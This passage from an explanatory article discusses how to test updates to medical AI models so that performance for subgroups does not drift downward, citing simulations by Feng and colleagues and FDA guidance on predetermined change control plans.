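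In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before, but after two changes the program was worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average final sensitivity under four policies.

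| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the proposals gradually got worse, comparing each one only with the latest approved version let sensitivity fall by more than seven points, although the margin was five. Always comparing with the first version largely prevented this. But a fixed reference becomes too easy to match once the program has improved. In the second simulation, using one let the program lose about five points that it kept under the stricter policies. If an update raised the Swahili score from 60% to 70%, a test against the original assistant would allow the next update to lower it to 58%.

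Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. With a two-point margin, no group could fall more than two points below its best score, apart from errors in the tests. The number of earlier versions doesn't require a correction, because the proposal has to pass against all of them. However, developers have to allow for the number of updates, since each one is another chance to approve a bad version by mistake. One of the researchers' policies limits the expected number of such mistakes to 0.2 in any 15 rounds of testing.

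Stricter tests delay some good updates. In a simulation with rapid improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the stricter policy, compared with 77.1% when proposed updates only had to match the latest version. The stricter policy also relies on the patient population staying much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions changed over time, it did worse on average than never updating.

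These simulations measured accuracy across all patients, but Feng and colleagues note that regulators can set requirements for separate subgroups. To apply the method to the health assistant, its developers would have to keep every released version, or at least save each version's answers to a fixed set of Swahili questions. If they reused those questions for years, they would also have to keep the questions out of the models' training data.

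### Planned changes to medical devices

In the US, a company that makes an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve updates in advance. The FDA explains how in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. The company submits a plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

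Under the guidance, testing methods must ensure that the device remains safe and effective "across the intended use populations". According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the guidance also calls for independent test data from several sites, representative of the people on whom doctors will use the device. The guidance is not binding, and companies can propose other ways to meet the law.

A device can become less accurate for a group while remaining safe and effective for it. If an update lowered a program's sensitivity for women over seventy from 92% to 89%, doctors might still find it useful, but more of these women would go undiagnosed. Representative test data would not reveal this unless the company compared the old and new versions separately for this group. The company could write this comparison into its plan by naming the groups, the earlier versions that each update has to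 match, and the margin allowed.

Regulators are still developing these rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued its own guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterward.

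In principles published with the British and Canadian regulators, the FDA says a plan can include ways to detect a change that misses its performance criteria, and to stop or reverse it. To reverse an update that harms a group, the company must still have a working copy of the old model.
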